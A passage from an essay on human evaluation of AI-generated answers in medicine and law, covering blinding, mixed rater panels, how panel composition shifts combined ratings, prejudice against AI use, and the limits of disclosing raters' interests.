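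*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no sign that blinding changed physicians' ratings of AI answers. The median was 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. However, the physicians who knew had written the prompts themselves, and satisfaction with their own prompts could have offset a dislike of AI.

Mixed panels can help with problems that blinding doesn't fix, including criteria that suit a profession. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, healthcare professionals and other people rated the same texts. The professionals rated two areas, while the others rated only empathy, which they could judge without medical training. A legal chatbot's developer could similarly have lawyers check the law in an answer and clients judge whether the answer was useful.

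If both groups judge the same thing, the combined result depends on how many raters come from each. Suppose 80% of lawyers and 40% of clients prefer an answer that tells the user to hire a lawyer. A panel with equal numbers of each favours that answer by 60 to 40, while a panel with three clients for every lawyer is evenly split. The developer should therefore examine each group's ratings separately before combining them.

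Clients have prejudices too. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent and less trustworthy when the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. Experts from a neighbouring field, or retired members of the profession, may know enough to spot real flaws and have less to lose.

Disclosure at least tells readers whose judgment they are relying on. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal exchanges, reports its three evaluators' judgments separately and discloses that one of them leads AI adoption at their law firm. This is better than reporting only an average, which would hide the difference between them. But with only one such evaluator, nobody can tell whether an unusual rating came from that role, greater familiarity with AI writing, or personal taste.

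Disclosing an interest may even make a rater more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found this effect in 2005 among advisers who helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when the other person knew how they were paid. The people they advised discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough.
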